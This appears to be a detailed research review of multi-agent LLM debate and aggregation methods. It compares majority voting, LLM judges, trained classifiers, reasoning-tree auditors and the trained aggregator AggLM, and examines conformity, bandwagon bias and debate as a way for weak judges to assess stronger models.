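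The number of unanimous errors may matter more to a later judge than the vote's accuracy. In experiments by Batra and colleagues, debate scored about one percentage point higher than majority voting for two of the three models, with a smaller and inconclusive gain for the third. But debate also led some dissenters to accept wrong answers, so unanimous errors were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after independent reflection.

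Whether a correct answer spreads depends heavily on how many debaters already hold it. Hao and colleagues tested this by showing GPT-4o four constructed answers from other debaters, with 250 cases in each condition. Its accuracy was 5.6% when none of the four was correct, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Debaters are therefore likely to settle on a wrong answer before the judge reads the debate when only a minority of them is right, which is when a judge could contribute most.

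### What longer debates add

Debaters may conform more when a debate has more rounds. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, the sycophancy scores of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B debaters on CommonsenseQA were typically lowest in the first round and rose as the debate went on. The researchers recommend stopping after two or three rounds.

In Shu's experiment, by contrast, debaters made nearly all their answer changes in the first round. Both findings can hold, because a debater can write more deferentially without changing its answer. The sycophancy score also applies to rounds that follow a disagreement, so later scores come from debates that remained unresolved. Those debates probably involve harder questions, which could explain part of the rise.

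Bertalanič and Fortuna show more directly that an extra round of debate can eliminate correct answers. When copies of Ministral debated GSM-Hard problems, at least one copy had the correct answer on 57.0% of them at the start, 59.3% after one exchange and 53.0% after two. When the copies worked alone, the share rose from 57.0% to 66.0% and then 67.0%.

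## Whether a judge does better than counting votes

Counting the debaters' votes takes almost no computation once they have answered, so a judge is only worth running if it is more accurate than the count. A judge helps when it picks a correct minority answer over a wrong majority, and hurts when it overrules a correct majority. Correct majorities are usually much more common than correct minorities, so a judge that is good at spotting wrong majorities can still lower the system's accuracy if it also overrules some correct ones.

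### The gain formula

Zhao and colleagues express this standard as a formula. It compares a system's final answers with a majority vote on the debaters' opening answers:

gain = H × R + M × I − V × L

The table explains the terms and gives the numbers for one experiment with 300 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of MMLU questions. The debaters were four copies of Qwen3-4B, each with small random changes to its weights so that the copies would make different mistakes. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

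| Term | Meaning | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| H (headroom) | Vote wrong, but at least one debater had the correct answer | 35 of 300 |
| R (recovery rate) | Share of those questions the system got right | 16 of 35 |
| M | Vote wrong, and no debater had the correct answer | 48 of 300 |
| I (new correctness) | Share of those questions the system got right | 2 of 48 |
| V | Vote right | 217 of 300 |
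| L (damage rate) | Share of those questions the system got wrong | 6 of 217 |

The system recovered 16 answers, found 2 that no debater had at the start, and lost 6, for a net gain of 12 questions, or 4 percentage points.

The formula is true by definition. A system gains on the vote when it is right and the vote is wrong, and loses when the reverse is true. The first two terms split the gains by whether a debater already had the correct answer. The middle term, which covers gains where no debater had it, is zero for a judge that must choose among the answers it reads.

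A high recovery rate doesn't guarantee a large gain. Another group of Qwen copies recovered 48% of its headroom, slightly more than the first group's 46%, but gained only 4 questions because it had just 25 answers to recover and damaged 9 correct ones. Four groups based on a different model, OLMo-3-7B, lost accuracy on the MATH-500 competition problems, finishing 0.3 to 1.7 points below their opening votes. They had room to improve, since on 3 to 6% of all questions the vote was wrong but a debater had the correct answer.

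### How much of the gain comes from the judge

The gains in these experiments come from the debate and the judge together. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues applied the same final step to the answers saved at each round: a majority vote, with a judge choosing only when the vote is tied. The table gives percentages averaged over four groups of Qwen3-4B debaters and five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

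| Answers used | Vote alone | Vote with judge | Tied votes | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening answers | 76.09 | 76.45 | 8.83 | 7.90 |
| After round 1 | 78.09 | 77.99 | 6.74 | 7.23 |
| After round 2 | 78.32 | 78.34 | 3.64 | 3.88 |
| After round 3 | 78.35 | 78.52 | 1.96 | 2.21 |
| After round 5 | 78.20 | 78.22 | 0.79 | 1.06 |

Sending the opening answers straight to the judge gained 0.36 points over the vote. Three rounds of debate followed by the same judge gained 2.43 points, so judging alone can't explain the improvement. After five rounds, the advantage over judging the opening answers ranged from 0.92 to 2.74 points across the four groups, and only the 0.92-point advantage could easily be due to chance.

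The comparison doesn't show that the debaters' arguments produced the improvement, because the debaters also reconsidered each question and the comparison didn't include debaters that reconsidered alone. In the experiments by Shu and by Bertalanič and Fortuna, reconsidering alone produced much or all of the improvement that debate did.

The judge itself made almost no difference to accuracy, changing it by between −0.10 and +0.36 points, depending on the round, compared with an arbitrary rule for ties. Even on the opening answers, where it had the most ties to decide, it got only about 4 percentage points more of the ties right than the arbitrary rule did. It could not overrule a clear majority, so these results don't show whether it could have recovered more of the headroom. A judge that could overrule majorities could have gained up to 7.9 points on the opening answers but only about 1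 point after round five, because most of the disagreement had gone by then.

Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that the models can tell good reasoning from bad. For each combination of two models and two question sets, they took 50 debates that opened with both correct and incorrect answers, and varied what one debater read before it answered again. In their main set-up, three short messages supporting the correct answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5% on average. A debater that followed any endorsement would also improve, so this result alone isn't evidence of checking. In a stricter test, they removed the answers and compared correct reasoning with incorrect reasoning. The correct reasoning left the debater more inclined towards the correct answer in all four combinations. A judge built on these models might therefore have some ability to recognise a correct minority, but these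 results don't show whether it has enough to do better than counting votes.

### A judge that overruled the wrong majorities

In *Minority Sentinel*, a judge could overrule any majority. The debaters were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to play a rigorous auditor, a balanced analyst and an intuitive challenger. They answered questions from six benchmarks, then debated for two rounds. Of 1,754 debates, 686 ended with two debaters against one, and the minority was right in 175 of those. Majority voting scored 74.3%, and a judge that sided with the minority in only those 175 debates would have scored 84.3%.

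GPT-4o read each full debate and gave a verdict. It overturned 70 majority answers that were wrong and 94 that the researchers count as right, so the system was 1.37 points less accurate than the majority vote.

GPT-4o recovered 40% of the correct minority answers (70 of 175) and overturned 18.4% of the correct majorities (94 of 511), so it was more than twice as likely to overturn a wrong majority as a right one. But correct majorities were 2.92 times as common as correct minorities (511/175), so the first rate had to be at least 2.92 times the second to match counting votes, and it was 2.17 times.

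GPT-4o departed from the majority in 24% of the split debates, close to the 25.5% in which a perfect judge would have done so, so copying the majority doesn't explain this failure. It often overturned the wrong majorities, but it still did better than chance, since overturning 164 at random would have corrected only about 42. Its agreement was also somewhat informative, as the majority was right in 80% of the splits where GPT-4o agreed with it, compared with 74.5% of all splits.

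GPT-4o may have given too little weight to the number of votes. In these debates, the side with two votes was right about three times as often as the other side, so a judge that ignored the count would discard useful evidence. In the readout formula, the majority should have started ahead, and only strong evidence for the minority should have overcome that lead.

The size of the loss is uncertain. A difference of 24 among 164 overturned verdicts is slightly less than two standard errors from zero, so the data are compatible with a loss of up to about 2.8 points, no effect, or at most a small gain.

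If the majority was right in all 511 of the other splits, the published totals imply that it was right in 793 of the 1,068 unanimous debates (74%). That is no better than in the split debates, although an answer should normally be more likely to be right when different models agree on it. One possible explanation is that both sides were wrong in some of the 511 splits. Overturning the majority in those cases would not have lowered the judge's score, and GPT-4o would have matched majority voting if 24 of its 94 supposed mistakes were of this kind. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appears on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. Its questions have only two options, so both sides of a split can't be wrong, yet the majority was right slightly less often in unanimous debates (84%) than in split ones (86%).

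How good a judge has to be to beat vote counting also varies by task. The table gives the break-even ratio for each benchmark, assuming the counts in *Minority Sentinel* are accurate.

| Benchmark | Split debates | Minority right | Recovery must exceed damage by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 115 | 54 | 1.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 33 | 14 | 1.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76 | 21 | 2.6 |
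| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76 | 16 | 3.8 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 236 | 49 | 3.8 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 150 | 21 | 6.1 |

If GPT-4o's ratio had been 2.17 on every benchmark, it would have done better than the vote on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge and worse on the other four. *Minority Sentinel* doesn't break down the judge's results by benchmark, so this is only a guess. But it suggests that designers should decide separately for each kind of question whether a judge may overrule a majority.

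### A classifier that seldom overrules

The researchers replaced the judge with LightGBM, a statistical classifier that combines many small decision trees. It estimates the probability that the minority is right from 22 features of the debate. Ten describe the debaters' behaviour, such as whether the minority held its position and how often each side's reasoning was endorsed. Four describe the vote. GPT-4o supplies the other eight by grading the reasoning without access to the correct answer. If the estimated probability is above a threshold, the system adopts the minority's answer.

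The classifier made 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones, a net gain of 1.71 points. It recovered only 22.3% of the correct minorities, far fewer than GPT-4o did, so its advantage came from overturning just 1.8% of the correct majorities.

That gain is probably somewhat inflated. The researchers trained the classifier on some of the debates and tested it on others, but then chose a separate threshold for each benchmark to maximise the gain on those same test predictions. ARC-Challenge had only 33 split debates to tune on. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, also chosen after the fact, the gain was 1.08 points. The gain was at least 1.31 points in each of 20 training runs with different random seeds, but every run used the same debates, so this doesn't show how the classifier would do on new ones.

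The comparison with GPT-4o was also uneven. The classifier was trained on debates with known answers, and its thresholds had to preserve at least 95% of the correct majority answers. GPT-4o had no training on this task and no such limit. A fairer test would ask GPT-4o for its confidence and let it overrule the majority only when that confidence exceeded a tuned threshold.

The classifier also didn't depend much on anyone assessing the arguments. Without GPT-4o's eight features, it still gained 1.43 points, and with the ten behavioural features alone, it gained 1.25. The most-used features were the counts of endorsements. A classifier that relies on such signs doesn't test whether any argument is valid, so by the definitions used for judges, it is closer to copying than to checking. It can beat the vote because the signs are informative, but it will err when a wrong minority behaves like a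 right one. The researchers attributed six of its nine mistakes to this and the other three to ambiguous questions.

### Auditing the point where the arguments part

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, kept a language model as the judge but changed what it reads. Their system splits each debater's reasoning into short steps and merges steps that are close in meaning, producing a tree that branches where the debaters' reasoning differs.

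At each division, a model called the auditor sees the shared steps, the next few steps on each branch, and the number of debaters behind each branch. It picks the branch with the sounder arithmetic, logic and assumptions, then moves to the next division until it reaches an answer. The system can also keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong.

In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices, a pepperoni pizza has 8, and the question is how many pizzas they need. One debater adds the cheese and pepperoni slices before converting them to pizzas, which can't work because the two kinds of pizza have different numbers of slices. Another counts Kate, whom the question mentions but doesn't list among the eaters, as a seventh person. The third correctly works out 36/12 + 24/8 = 6. The auditor compares the debaters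 at the steps where these mistakes occur, so it doesn't have to weigh three long, fluent solutions against one another.

Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on disagreements where one branch led to the correct answer and another to a wrong one. They varied which branch had more supporters so the auditor couldn't succeed by always following the larger one.

In tests with small Llama and Qwen2.5 models, across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, the auditor beat the majority vote by about 3.2 points on average. An ordinary judge that read the full reasoning beat the vote in only 5 of the 16 comparisons.

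For two benchmarks, the researchers separated questions that the majority got right from those that only a minority got right. AMC is a set of problems from American school mathematics competitions. The "solver" is a model that writes its own solution instead of choosing one. The figures are percentages of correct final answers.

| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
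|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 89.60 | 6.70 | 83.33 | 72.73 |
| Solver | 76.87 | 34.65 | 75.00 | 3.64 |
| Auditor | 97.28 | 65.35 | 91.67 | 81.82 |

On GSM8K, the judge chose the correct answer in 6.70% of cases where only a minority of debaters gave it, and overruled the majority in 10.40% of cases where the majority was right. Overruling at random would have been better, because the judge was more likely to overrule a correct majority than a wrong one. On AMC, it was more than four times as likely to choose a correct minority answer as to overrule a correct majority.

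The AMC result deserves little weight. Yang and colleagues don't say how many cases it covers, or which system and model they came from. The judge's percentages could come from as few as 8 correct answers out of 11 and 10 out of 12. With 11 cases, the true recovery rate could be from about 39% to 94%. Those counts would mean the judge beat the vote by six questions. The overall AMC scores fit a test of 83 questions, so that would be a gain of 7 points, but the judge's largest gain over the vote in the main results was 2.8 points. The solver's 3.64% is impossible with 11 cases and may be a misprint for 36.4%, or 4 out of 11.

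The low figure for GSM8K is more informative because the solver, a model that wrote out its own solution, got about a third of these questions right, while the judge chose the correct answer on only one in fifteen. The judge wrote an average of 64 tokens per question across the tasks and the solver 487, so the judge may not have had room to redo the arithmetic and may have gone along with the majority instead. It may also have found the majority's mistakes persuasive because it was prone to the same ones. AMC problems are much harder for these models, and the vote got fewer than one in five right. Wrong majorities there may rest on visibly poor reasoning, which would make them easier to reject, but with so few cases there may be no real difference between the two tasks.

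Yang and colleagues ran a larger comparison on about 2,400 factual questions from MuSiQue, which require combining several facts, and 3,000 from TriviaQA. Three models answered independently, without debating. The table compares the methods on questions where the models disagreed. The damage rates and ratios are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Method and questions | Recovery | Damage | Recovery ÷ damage | Needed to break even |
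|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, MuSiQue | 51.2% | 37% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Trained auditor, MuSiQue | 64.8% | 22% | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Judge, TriviaQA | 53.0% | 28% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Trained auditor, TriviaQA | 47.7% | 5% | 10 | 2.4 |

The judge gained 0.66 points on MuSiQue, which could be chance, and lost 1.34 on TriviaQA, which probably wasn't. The trained auditor gained 4.38 and 3.50 points respectively. On TriviaQA, the auditor recovered fewer correct minority answers than the judge but still scored much higher because it overturned so few correct majorities, much like the classifier in *Minority Sentinel*.

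An auditor without the training gained 2.52 points on MuSiQue and 1.06 on TriviaQA. Comparing short stretches of reasoning therefore seems to help by itself, and training adds to it. Yang and colleagues didn't give the ordinary judge the same training, so it isn't clear how much of the trained auditor's lead depends on the tree.

These methods could not have corrected most of the vote's mistakes, because none of the three models had the correct answer. This was the case for 83% of the vote's errors on MuSiQue and 76% of those on TriviaQA. A judge that has to choose among the models' answers would get all of these questions wrong too.

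### Training a model to combine answers

A judge that can write its own answer may avoid this limit. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (*The Majority is not always right*, 2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to read eight solutions to a mathematics problem and produce a final one. They told the model in its prompt that any, all or none of the solutions might be correct. The eight solutions came from separate attempts by the same model, so there was no debate.

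The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They tested the trained model, AggLM, on four sets of 30 competition problems, dividing 128 solutions per problem into 16 groups of eight. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
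|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 50.91 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 22.84 |
| Majority vote | 67.92 | 45.89 | 29.01 | 26.72 |
| Same model, untrained | 63.57 | 44.85 | 29.52 | 27.91 |
| AggLM | 70.69 | 50.00 | 33.34 | 32.07 |
| At least one solution correct | 76.48 | 61.38 | 36.67 | 44.27 |

Before training, the model did worse than the majority vote on two sets and slightly better on the other two. After training, it beat the vote by 2.8 to 5.4 points. On a set of 30 problems, a gain of 4 points is little more than one extra problem solved, and repeated sampling doesn't make up for having so few problems. But AggLM beat the vote on all four sets, and it did so again, by 0.8 to 8.4 points, when it combined solutions from Qwen3-8B, a larger and stronger model.

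Training the original model to solve the same problems by itself raised its accuracy on AIME 2025 only from 35.68% to 37.19%, so AggLM must have made use of the eight solutions and not just become better at solving problems. AceMath-72B, a larger model built to score mathematical solutions but without AggLM's training, reached 40.35% on AIME 2025 when it picked the best of the eight, well below the vote.

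The mix of training examples mattered a lot. The researchers called an example hard if the majority of the eight solutions was wrong and easy if it was right. They kept all the hard examples and varied the number of easy ones.

| Easy examples per 100 hard ones | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46.06 |
| 5 | 48.65 |
| 50 | 50.00 |
| 270 (all of them) | 46.70 |
| No training | 44.85 |

This pattern fits the gain formula. If every training example has a wrong majority, agreeing with the majority never earns a reward, so the model doesn't learn when to keep the majority answer. When all the easy examples are included, nearly three-quarters of the examples have a right majority, so following it usually earns a reward. The researchers give the related explanation that hard examples alone produce too few rewards to learn from, while too many easy ones give the model little practice at recovering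 correct minority answers. AggLM's gains were largest when few of the eight solutions agreed, and it roughly matched the majority vote when most of them did.

AggLM could also find correct answers that were missing from all eight solutions, which is the middle term of the formula. In one geometry problem, it worked out such an answer, 510. Its written reasoning shows that the solutions still influenced it to some extent. When it noticed that its answer differed from theirs, it considered switching to 508, which one solution had given, before returning to 510.

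### Choosing an answer or writing a new one

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, found the opposite of what AggLM's success might suggest. On 42 tasks in seven categories, many of them open-ended, they compared three ways of turning a mixed team's answers into one: having a judge select an answer, having the team vote, and having a model blend the answers into a new one. Other models compared each result with an answer from a single copy of Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means they rated the two equally good.

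Selection by a judge had a win rate of 0.810, compared with 0.496 for voting and 0.179 for blending. The graders didn't prefer the blended answer to the single model's on any of the 42 tasks. We can't infer much from the voting result about questions with fixed answers, because there is no natural way to count votes when every answer is a different piece of text.

The advantage of selection is smaller than it looks. When the researchers used graders that had not helped select the answers, win rates fell by 53 to 67%, although the methods ranked in nearly the same order. They attribute the drop partly to the fact that models are likely to approve of answers they chose themselves.

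Maryanskyy and colleagues use a simple model to explain when a selecting judge is worth having. Let M be the average quality of the team's answers and O the average quality of the best answer on each task. A judge of skill s delivers

quality = s × O + (1 − s) × M

A judge that picks at random has a skill of 0, and one that always picks the best answer has a skill of 1. If the alternative is a single strong model of quality B, the team does better only when

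s > (B − M) / (O − M)

Suppose the team's answers average 60 points out of 100, the best answer on each task averages 90, and the strong model scores 70. The team then beats the strong model only if the answers the judge picks score, on average, more than a third of the way from 60 to 90. If the team consists of identical models whose answers are all equally good, the best answer scores the same as the average one, and the judge can't improve the result. Three copies of Claude Opus came close to this, with a win rate of 0.512, and the independent graders called all 756 comparisons between their answers and the single model's a tie.

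The straight-line formula assumes that blending answers is no better than choosing one at random. That may hold for a model that mixes good and bad answers because its instructions tell it to combine them. AggLM could also write something new, but its training rewarded only correct answers, so it could learn to adopt one solution unchanged when that worked better. Its tasks also had a single number as the answer, whereas a blended essay can be worse than the best essay that went into it without containing any outright mistake.

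## Whether verdicts follow the arguments or other cues

A judge that does better than a vote may be recognising sound arguments or responding to something that often accompanies them, such as a longer explanation or a more capable author. Experimenters can tell which by changing one cue while keeping the candidate answers the same.

### Telling a judge what most people prefer

Ye and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Justice or Prejudice?* to measure twelve biases in single judges. In their bandwagon test, a judge compares two responses to the same prompt, then compares them again after being told that most people prefer one of them. The judge gets no reason for that preference, so if it switches to the popular response, it is copying the majority's stated choice.

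Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, repeated the test with judges that debate. A judge scored both responses, a critic replied under instructions that encouraged disagreement, and the judge could then revise its scores. They measured the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the prompt changed. On 480 pairs of responses to open-ended questions, R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B kept 72.8% of its verdicts when told which response was popular. After one exchange with a critic, it kept between 64.2% and 72.1%, depending on which model played the critic.

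Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but the judge may just have become less stable. Their measure counts every changed verdict, including changes away from the popular response. After debate, the judge was also less consistent when the only change to the prompt was a request to reason about the task first, which gives no hint about which response is better. It kept 79.5% of its verdicts before the debate and 64.4% to 75.2% after one exchange. With every critic, this drop was larger than the one in the bandwagon test. Showing that debate makes judges follow the crowd would require counting only the switches towards the popular response and comparing them with the switches that happen when the prompt stays the same.

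They also tested a judge that reads the verdicts of several other judges. It was about as biased as a single judge when it had to select one of those verdicts, but less biased when it wrote its own.

### Outnumbered by wrong peers

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, gave one model the answers and reasons of five peers and asked it for a final answer. The model acted as a judge that may give its own answer, though this wasn't a debate because the peers didn't reply to one another. They told some peers to argue for a particular wrong option, and the others answered honestly. In the first experiment, the judge and peers were all copies of the same model.

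The table gives the judge's accuracy on 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions with ten options each, calculated from the published results for each group of subjects.

| Wrong peers out of five | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, no peers | 55.9% | 46.4% | 41.1% | 39.1% |
| 0 | 60.7% | 46.6% | 41.6% | 39.1% |
| 1 | 58.9% | 46.7% | 41.5% | 38.8% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 45.2% | 37.2% | 36.4% |
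| 3 | 48.8% | 31.3% | 23.1% | 29.9% |
| 4 | 35.6% | 18.2% | 10.7% | 24.7% |
| 5 | 25.2% | 10.0% | 0.5% | 22.1% |

Adding a third wrong peer, which gave the wrong answer a majority, lowered the judges' scores by between 6.5 and 14 points. But the judges weren't simply counting votes. A majority vote would have scored zero from that row down, because three peers backing the same wrong option would always win, while GPT-4o still answered almost half the questions correctly.

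When all five peers were wrong, GPT-4o scored 25.2%, compared with 55.9% on its own, so it must have given up more than half of the answers it could get right alone. Gemma3-12B scored well below the 10% expected from random guessing, so it was almost always following its peers.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the number of peers giving the wrong answer, because each additional wrong peer replaced an honest one and supplied another argument for that answer. The judge's instructions may also have encouraged it to go along with its peers. They asked it to base its answer on the peers' responses and not to explain its reasons, so it couldn't work through the question in writing before answering.

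Wrong peers also swayed a model that reasons before it answers, though less. Ko and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini on BBQ, a benchmark of short stories that checks whether models rely on social stereotypes. In half of the benchmark, the story contains the answer, so a judge could check it by rereading. On the questions of this kind about race and ethnicity, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 99.5% with no wrong peers to 71.7% when all five were wrong. With the same kind of peers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 51.6%.

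### Stronger, longer and more rhetorical arguments

To study the effect of expertise, the researchers varied which model wrote the wrong arguments. They didn't tell the judge which model had written them, so it could respond only to the text. When three peers gave wrong arguments, a Qwen2.5-7B judge scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro if the peers were copies of itself and 22.6% if they were the larger Qwen2.5-14B. A Qwen2.5-14B judge scored 31.3% against copies of itself and 37.4% against the smaller model.

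Ko and colleagues call this "perceived expertise", but the judge may not be deferring to experts. A larger model probably writes a more plausible case for a wrong answer, with flaws that are harder for the judge to find. The researchers could test for deference by changing only the name of the text's supposed author.

Length had a smaller effect on most questions. A single wrong peer gave either one sentence or three paragraphs in support of its answer. On MMLU-Pro, the longer argument lowered accuracy by 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-14B and 1.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. On BBQ questions whose story gives the answer, it lowered accuracy by about 10 points for the 14B model and 3 for the 7B model.

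The researchers suggest that a long argument can do as much damage as additional wrong peers. This roughly holds for the 7B model, where three paragraphs from one wrong peer did about as much damage as a second wrong peer. For the 14B model, the longer argument did only about half as much damage. Three paragraphs also contain more claims than one sentence, so the judge may have responded to the content as well as the length.

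Finally, three peers arguing for wrong answers appealed to their own credibility, to logic and evidence, or to emotion. None of these styles made their arguments more effective against Qwen2.5-7B, and a few slightly raised its accuracy. Against Qwen2.5-14B, the appeals to credibility and logic lowered accuracy in every MMLU-Pro subject group. All three styles also lowered accuracy, by up to 7 points, on BBQ questions where the story doesn't contain the answer, but had no effect where it does. Length had the opposite pattern, lowering the 14B model's accuracy only where the story contains the answer. So it is hard to say in general which questions make a judge easier to persuade.

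When asked for explanations, the judges sometimes cited these cues. In one BBQ story, a man throws a bottle at a bartender and a fight starts. A Qwen2.5-14B judge whose three peers were all wrong answered that nobody could tell who started it, and cited the majority of the responses as its first reason. It wrote this explanation after its answer, so the explanation may not reflect how it decided, but few explanations describe copying this explicitly.

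### When the judge can't see the evidence

These experiments all test whether a judge can resist bad arguments, while debates with assigned sides, which give the judge no majority or consensus to follow, test whether it can use good ones.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had debaters argue about a story that the judge couldn't read. Weaker language models acting as judges answered 76% of the questions correctly after a debate and 48% without one. Human judges answered 88% and 60% correctly. Since the judges couldn't look up the answers, the debaters must have supplied something useful, most obviously quotations from the story.

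Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, added tasks where the judge saw the whole problem, including mathematics, coding and logic. On these tasks, debate had a much smaller advantage over consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Debate may therefore have helped in the earlier experiments mainly by showing judges evidence they lacked, rather than by helping them reason about evidence they had.

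Comparing debate with an adviser can also make debate look better than it is. If the experimenter makes the adviser argue for a wrong answer half the time, a judge that always accepts the adviser's answer will be right only half the time. The comparison is fairer when the adviser argues for the answer it would give on its own.

### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with consultancy. In the debate version, one debater, the proposer, writes a solution, and the other, the critic, says whether it is correct and why. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges the solution. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither debater has to argue against its own assessment, so the critic can agree with the proposer, and the judge can accept mistakes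 they share.

The researchers tested five pairs of debater and judge models. Three pairs worked on 976 competitive programming problems, and the other two worked on 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples and drawing the resulting grid. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution.

Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge could score well by approving everything. To prevent this, Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, which averages one score for how well the judge identified correct solutions and another for how well it identified incorrect ones.

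Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points with Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, 14.0 with Gemini 3 Flash and 15.7 with Claude Opus 4.5. It made no clear difference with gpt-oss-20B (+1.4) or Qwen3-4B (−0.2). In the three cases where debate helped, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions than under consultancy, a drop equal to 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points of all solutions, and rejected about as many correct ones.

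### What the critic, the rebuttals and the defence each add

To find out which part of the debate affected the verdicts, the researchers also had the judge decide after reading only the solution, or only the solution and the critic's opening. The solutions were the same in nearly all of these comparisons, so the changes in verdicts came from the added text and any randomness in the judge.

| Judge | Macro-F1 gain from the critic's opening | Verdicts unchanged by the rebuttals | Verdicts unchanged by the proposer's defence, with no critic |
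|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +17.7 points | 99.2% | 71.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +14.0 points | 94.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +18.5 points | 96.3% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | −1.6 points | 93.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.3 points | 86.6% | 80.2% |

The first column compares a judge that sees only the solution with one that also sees the critic's opening. In the three pairs that benefited from debate, the opening accounts for the whole gain. The middle column compares that second judge with one that also reads the later speeches. The later speeches changed few verdicts and didn't significantly change any of the three scores.

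The last column concerns the proposer's defence of its own solution. The defence changed many more verdicts on the ARC puzzles, mostly towards approval, though Gemini's solutions weren't always the same with and without it. With the defence, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 2.5% of correct solutions instead of 21.0%, but approved 27.7% of wrong ones instead of 16.0%. The defence helped overall because most of the solutions were correct.

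A judge might keep its verdict after the rebuttals because it ignored them, because the opening had already settled the matter, or because there was nothing to rebut. The critic agreed with the proposer in 70% to 79% of the debates in the three pairs that benefited. If all the changed verdicts came from disputed debates, the verdict would have stayed the same in 97% of those debates for Gemini 3 Flash, 84% for Qwen3.5-35B and 72% for Claude Opus 4.5. These are lower limits because some changes came from undisputed debates.

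In one debate, the gpt-oss-20B judge ignored a rebuttal. The program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic pointed to that input in its last speech, though it misstated what the program would print. The judge then falsely claimed that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

Another debate shows that a good objection can decide the verdict. The task was to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total, and the program accepted some totals that no tree could have. When a Qwen3.5-35B judge read only the program, it traced the problem's examples and one trivial case, then approved the program. In the debate, the critic explained what the smallest possible total was. The judge rederived this minimum, tried a three-node tree that neither debater had mentioned, and rejected the program, after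 which further speeches added little.

To tell these explanations apart on a larger scale, experimenters need debates where the opening is wrong and a rebuttal corrects it. In one debate, the critic skipped a line while tracing a correct program and rejected the program as a result, and the proposer pointed out the skipped line. A judge that reads such replies carefully should reject fewer correct programs after the rebuttals. Qwen3.5-35B rejected a correct program in 3.4% of cases both before and after them. The rebuttals therefore didn't protect correct programs overall, though they may have corrected some mistakes while leading to new ones.

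### Checking the critic or copying it

The judges that benefited ended up about as accurate as their critics. Elasky and colleagues describe them as importing the critic's signal, but a judge that copied the critic's verdict without testing it would also be as accurate as the critic. The table compares the judge's error rates with those of the critic's own verdicts, which a copying judge would share.

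| Judge | Sees only the solution | Also sees the critic's opening | Would have copied the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.0% | 20.0% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7% | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 16.7% | 18.0% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.1% | 22.6% | 23.7% |

None of the three judges that benefited clearly improved on its critic. The largest difference, 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4.5, is about two puzzles out of 119. Qwen3.5-35B and its critic also made each type of error at similar rates. The judge approved a wrong program in 7.9% of cases and rejected a correct one in 3.4%, compared with 7.2% and 3.5% for the critic. A judge that tested the critic's claims should have rejected some false objections or found some errors the critic had missed. Qwen3.5-35B may have done this and made new mistakes elsewhere, as these totals don't show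 whether it and its critic were wrong about the same programs.

A further experiment makes copying seem more likely. The researchers kept the transcripts from the Qwen debates and reran only the verdicts, using a stronger judge, a simpler prompt, or both.

| Judge and prompt | Solution only | With the proposer's defence | With the critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
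| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 |

When the four judges saw only the solution, their macro-F1 scores ranged from 66.1 to 80.1. When they also saw the critic's opening, their scores were all within 0.1 points of one another. Based on the critic's published error rates, its own verdicts would score about 85.6. Judges of such different ability are unlikely to reach almost the same score independently, but they would if they mostly adopted the same critic's verdicts.

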